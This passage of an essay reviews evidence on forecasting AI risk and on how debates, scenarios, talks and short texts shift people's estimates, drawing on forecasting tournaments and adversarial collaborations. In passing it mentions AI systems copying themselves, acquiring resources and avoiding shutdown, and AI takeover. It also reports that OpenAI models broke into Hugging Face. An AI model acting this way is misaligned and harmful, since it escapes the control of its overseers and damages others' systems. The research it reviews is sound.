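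The comparison is also less damaging to game theory than it appears from the table. Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models of the disputes. They reported spending nearly 40 minutes on each dispute in the first study, and those who took longer did no better. Their scores therefore measure the judgement of people who know game theory, and are little evidence of whether a model such as *Racing to the Precipice* would predict well if fitted to a real race. However, in his commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that the design of the first study had if anything favoured the game theorists.

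A later test helps to explain why role play works. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to think through how each side in nine conflicts would see the situation, without acting it out. Naval postgraduate students got 31 percent right and second-year undergraduates got 33 percent, compared with 28 percent expected from guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts got 60 percent. ACCA's *A matter of perspective* describes 25 related experiments by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, with 2,816 Americans and Israelis. They never found that imagining another person's perspective made people better at judging what that person thought or wanted. The advantage of role play seems to come from having other people respond, as Schelling expected.

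Like role-playing, comparing a conflict with similar past ones helps forecasters. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who did this systematically were right 45 percent of the time. The method needs similar past conflicts, which are scarce for advanced AI.

Even in Green's results, a single role play was wrong almost four times in ten, but the most common outcome across all the groups that played the same dispute was right in seven cases out of eight. An official who attends one AI exercise sees only one run and cannot tell whether other groups would have reached the same outcome.

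An accurate game may also fail to persuade anyone. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives role-play the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. The executives behaved so differently in the game from how they believed companies would behave that they ignored the results. One of the company's managers later told Green that "the role-playing exercise had already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

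### Would AI experts react in the same way?

Expertise did not protect the mechanics or the forecasters in Istanbul, so there is no reason to assume that it protects AI researchers. They may be more susceptible in one respect, because Tversky and Koehler found that estimates for the parts of an event exceeded the estimate for the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, and an AI catastrophe has no frequency to judge. But many AI researchers have thought about the risk for years and regularly defend a particular estimate, so a change of wording might move them less than it moves a student considering a Californian flood for the first time. Neither argument is based on data about AI.

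Applying Carroll's results with students to the players of a four-hour game is also conjecture. The game has much more time to make a future vivid, but it also contains arguments, and players can learn from one another. If they leave more worried, imagining that future is one of several possible causes.

Green's results apply best to narrow questions about people, such as how Beijing would respond to a particular offer to pause AI development. That situation resembles the Euphrates dispute, which involved two governments, a mediator and a decision due soon. The results apply poorly to estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity. In Green's role plays, the forecast was whatever the players agreed on, and no facilitator had to decide whether a plan worked. Every party was also human, whereas in an AI exercise someone has to play a system more capable than any person.

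An experiment on splitting would be easy to run with AI researchers. Each would be randomly assigned to read Carlsmith's six premises, the four survival stories or neither, and would then give a single overall probability of catastrophe. Any consistent difference between the first two groups would come from the texts and how they divide up the problem. Comparing each of these groups with the third would show which text had changed its readers' estimates.

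## Measured changes in beliefs about AI risk

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but researchers have measured how people's views on AI risk respond to long arguments with opponents, an imagined crisis, a public talk and a short article.

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

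In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

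They would find this puzzling if the forecasters had weighed evidence methodically, since people who share evidence should tend to converge. It makes more sense to them if the forecasters were seeking support for what they already believed, which is safer when nobody will check the answer for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to make an extreme forecast for 2024.

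Some readers blamed the tournament itself, because AI was one topic among many, discussion tailed off, and the experts may have included few people who could make the best case for AI risk. The institute designed a second project partly to test these objections.

### Eight weeks on one question

The second project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who already disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call half of them sceptics and the other half concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

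The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

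Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which was defined more narrowly than in Carlsmith's work. Humanity had to die out, or collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year and stay there for a million years. A future in which AI held all the power while billions of people lived on would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so by that measure they moved slightly away from the concerned participants.

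Even the fall from 25 to 20 percent may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited how politicians and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began. Another had shifted some probability from an existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The project had no comparison group of similar people who didn't debate during those two months, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

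Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run a new study together to test their disagreement, which isn't possible for a question about what will have happened to humanity by 2100.

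Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between the concerned and sceptical sides, because each could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares frames the question in the first way and Carlsmith in the second.

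### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most of the cruxes they then forecast would have an answer by 2030. For a crux to be good, either answer has to be reasonably likely, and the answer has to matter to the risk estimate.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25 percent chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

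Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic who now says 0.1 percent therefore can't expect a single question to change their mind much, because a more than 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent would already put the average above 0.1 percent.

Some answers would move the two sides further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, Soares among them, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. A concerned participant whom the report calls Riley put the risk at 30 percent and the chance of this happening at 20 percent. Riley's estimate of the risk would drop to 15 percent if it happened and rise to about 34 percent if it didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates either way. The most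 informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so both sides gave weight to the views of people they already trusted.

Whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 is often debated, but it made no difference to the beliefs about AI risk of the median person on either side.

The groups were much closer on some longer-range questions. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, where "very bad" included extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery. The table gives each group's median estimates in percent.

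| When a very bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 | 7.6 |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3 | 12 |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1 | 20 |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40 | 30 |

The first three rows don't add up to the fourth because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to get from very capable AI to AI that runs the world. Because of this difference in timing, the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ more than a hundredfold.

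Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups accepted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, so a toy model of catastrophe was unlikely to persuade them. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out once humans arrived. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would count for more. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any essay. The break-in may not fit any of their questions exactly, but the institute could learn a lot by asking the same 11 people for their estimates again.

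### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had considered 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

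On the four questions, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. Faster progress in language models drove the outcomes of all four, so the questions were not independent tests. If they amount to little more than one test, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes independence.

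Across all the questions in their fields, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Experts on climate technology had also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

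Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scoring of AI forecasts, including his own, covers a later period. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that things they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

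This record weakens the sceptics' presumption of slow change, at least for what AI can do. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century, so learning that it will come sooner leaves open whether its goals will be dangerous and whether people could contain it. The institute also found no significant link between tournament participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

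Skill at predicting technology may not carry over to predicting how societies respond to it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that the technical predictions in an early scenario by Kokotajlo held up well, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers still have to find out how well these systems handle conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" All but the first of Carlsmith's premises take that form.

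### Imagining a crisis with China

Only one of the studies comes close to testing how a scenario affects people's beliefs. A researcher working on AI arms races recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being President of the United States. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China will give it control of the country's systems, including its weapons. The President's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. Thirty-eight percent of those who read this scenario authorised the strike.

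Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next 100 years. The table gives the results in percent.

| Form of cooperation | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39 | 48 |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23 | 28 |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13 | 19 |
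| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13 | 20 |

People who had imagined the crisis gave higher estimates for all four. Students in Carroll's experiments expected an outcome more after imagining it, so imagining a confrontation could have made cooperation seem less likely. Perhaps these readers thought that a close call would frighten both governments into an agreement. If the effect is real and officials share it, it would be welcome, because in a stag hunt a government has more reason to hold back when it is more confident that its rival will.

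The experiment is too small to establish that the effect is real. If individual answers typically lie about 25 points from their average, two groups of 21 would often differ by 8 points by chance, and the largest difference in the table is 9. All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in 25. But someone who is hopeful about inspections is probably also hopeful about a pause, so a few optimists in one group could raise all four estimates. If the test treated the four answers as independent, the p-value of 0.04 is too low.

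The other group read nothing. A text about a successful treaty, or just more time thinking about China, might have had the same effect as the text about the crisis. The experiment also didn't measure beliefs about the chance of war or catastrophe, so the readers could have become both more hopeful about treaties and more frightened.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The whole event, including audience questions, took about an hour.

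*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's beliefs changed. One of the study's two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

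The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, the smallest change a median can show on this scale. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

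The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 percent | none | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | none | 20 percent | −4 points |

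One person had heard nothing at all. The natural reading is that newcomers had more to learn, but they may also have been less able to spot weak points in the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have benefited more from the counterarguments, though only two experts changed their answers.

The effect might not last. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. If hearing the case once permanently raised a person's estimate by 12 points, those who had already heard it many times should have started out higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or people later come across good replies. Alternatively, newcomers who choose to attend a talk with that title may already be unusually worried. A survey of the same people a few months later would help separate these explanations.

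Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest gains among people with little prior familiarity. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the changes were real updates of belief. But someone swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident afterwards, so the pattern doesn't show whether people learned something or were just persuaded.

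The paper reports that the pattern of rises and falls is 3,734 times as likely under its best-fitting hypothesis as it would be if people were equally likely to move up or down, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But people answered the same question again just after an hour-long argument for one side, and the paper acknowledges that social pressure may have affected their answers. The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent, though that question did not assume that companies go unimpeded.

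### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each person read one text, which took about three minutes, then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, including 21 percent who were much more concerned.

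Readers reported that their views had changed, but Wilson did not ask for those views beforehand. People who have just read a warning may say that it worried them because that seems to be the expected answer. Without a comparison group that read something unrelated, we can't tell how many would have said so anyway. Wilson considers the result confirmation that short texts can change public opinion, but the study's design can't support that conclusion.

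The comparison between the texts is more informative because all four groups faced the same pressure to please. The differences among the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. On average, a story about humanity gradually losing control had the largest effect and an explanation of why AI systems might seek power had the smallest, as one would expect if stories persuade better than arguments.

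### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a survey of players' beliefs before and after an AI tabletop exercise. The available evidence consists of facilitators' impressions, as with Intelligence Rising, and accounts by individual players such as Adler.

Of the other studies, only the crisis experiment compared people who had gone through the exercise with people who hadn't, and it did not specifically recruit experts. The two projects with experts tested debate, not models or games. None of the studies appears to have asked people for their estimates again months later, and apart from the tournament's short-term questions, nobody has checked whether those who changed their minds became more accurate.

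A group that already runs exercises could fill most of these gaps. It could ask everyone who signs up for their estimates, choose at random who plays first, and survey everyone again after the first games and three months later, before the rest play. Both groups would have volunteered and followed the same news, so any consistent difference between them would come from the game. If individual changes vary by about 15 points around their average, the organisers would need roughly 100 players and 100 people waiting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 6 points, about the size of the one at Harvard. That would take eight or nine sessions of 12 players. The actual number of sessions would be higher because players in the same session influence one another, but the AI Futures Project has already run more than 30.

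The same survey could test accuracy if it included questions with answers due within a year, such as whether Congress will require safety tests for AI models or whether China and the United States will agree to inspections. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a player's forecast rises from 30 to 50 percent after a game, the score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event happens and worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if it doesn't. The questions would need to cover several countries and kinds of event, because otherwise one surprise, such as a serious AI accident, could decide most of them.
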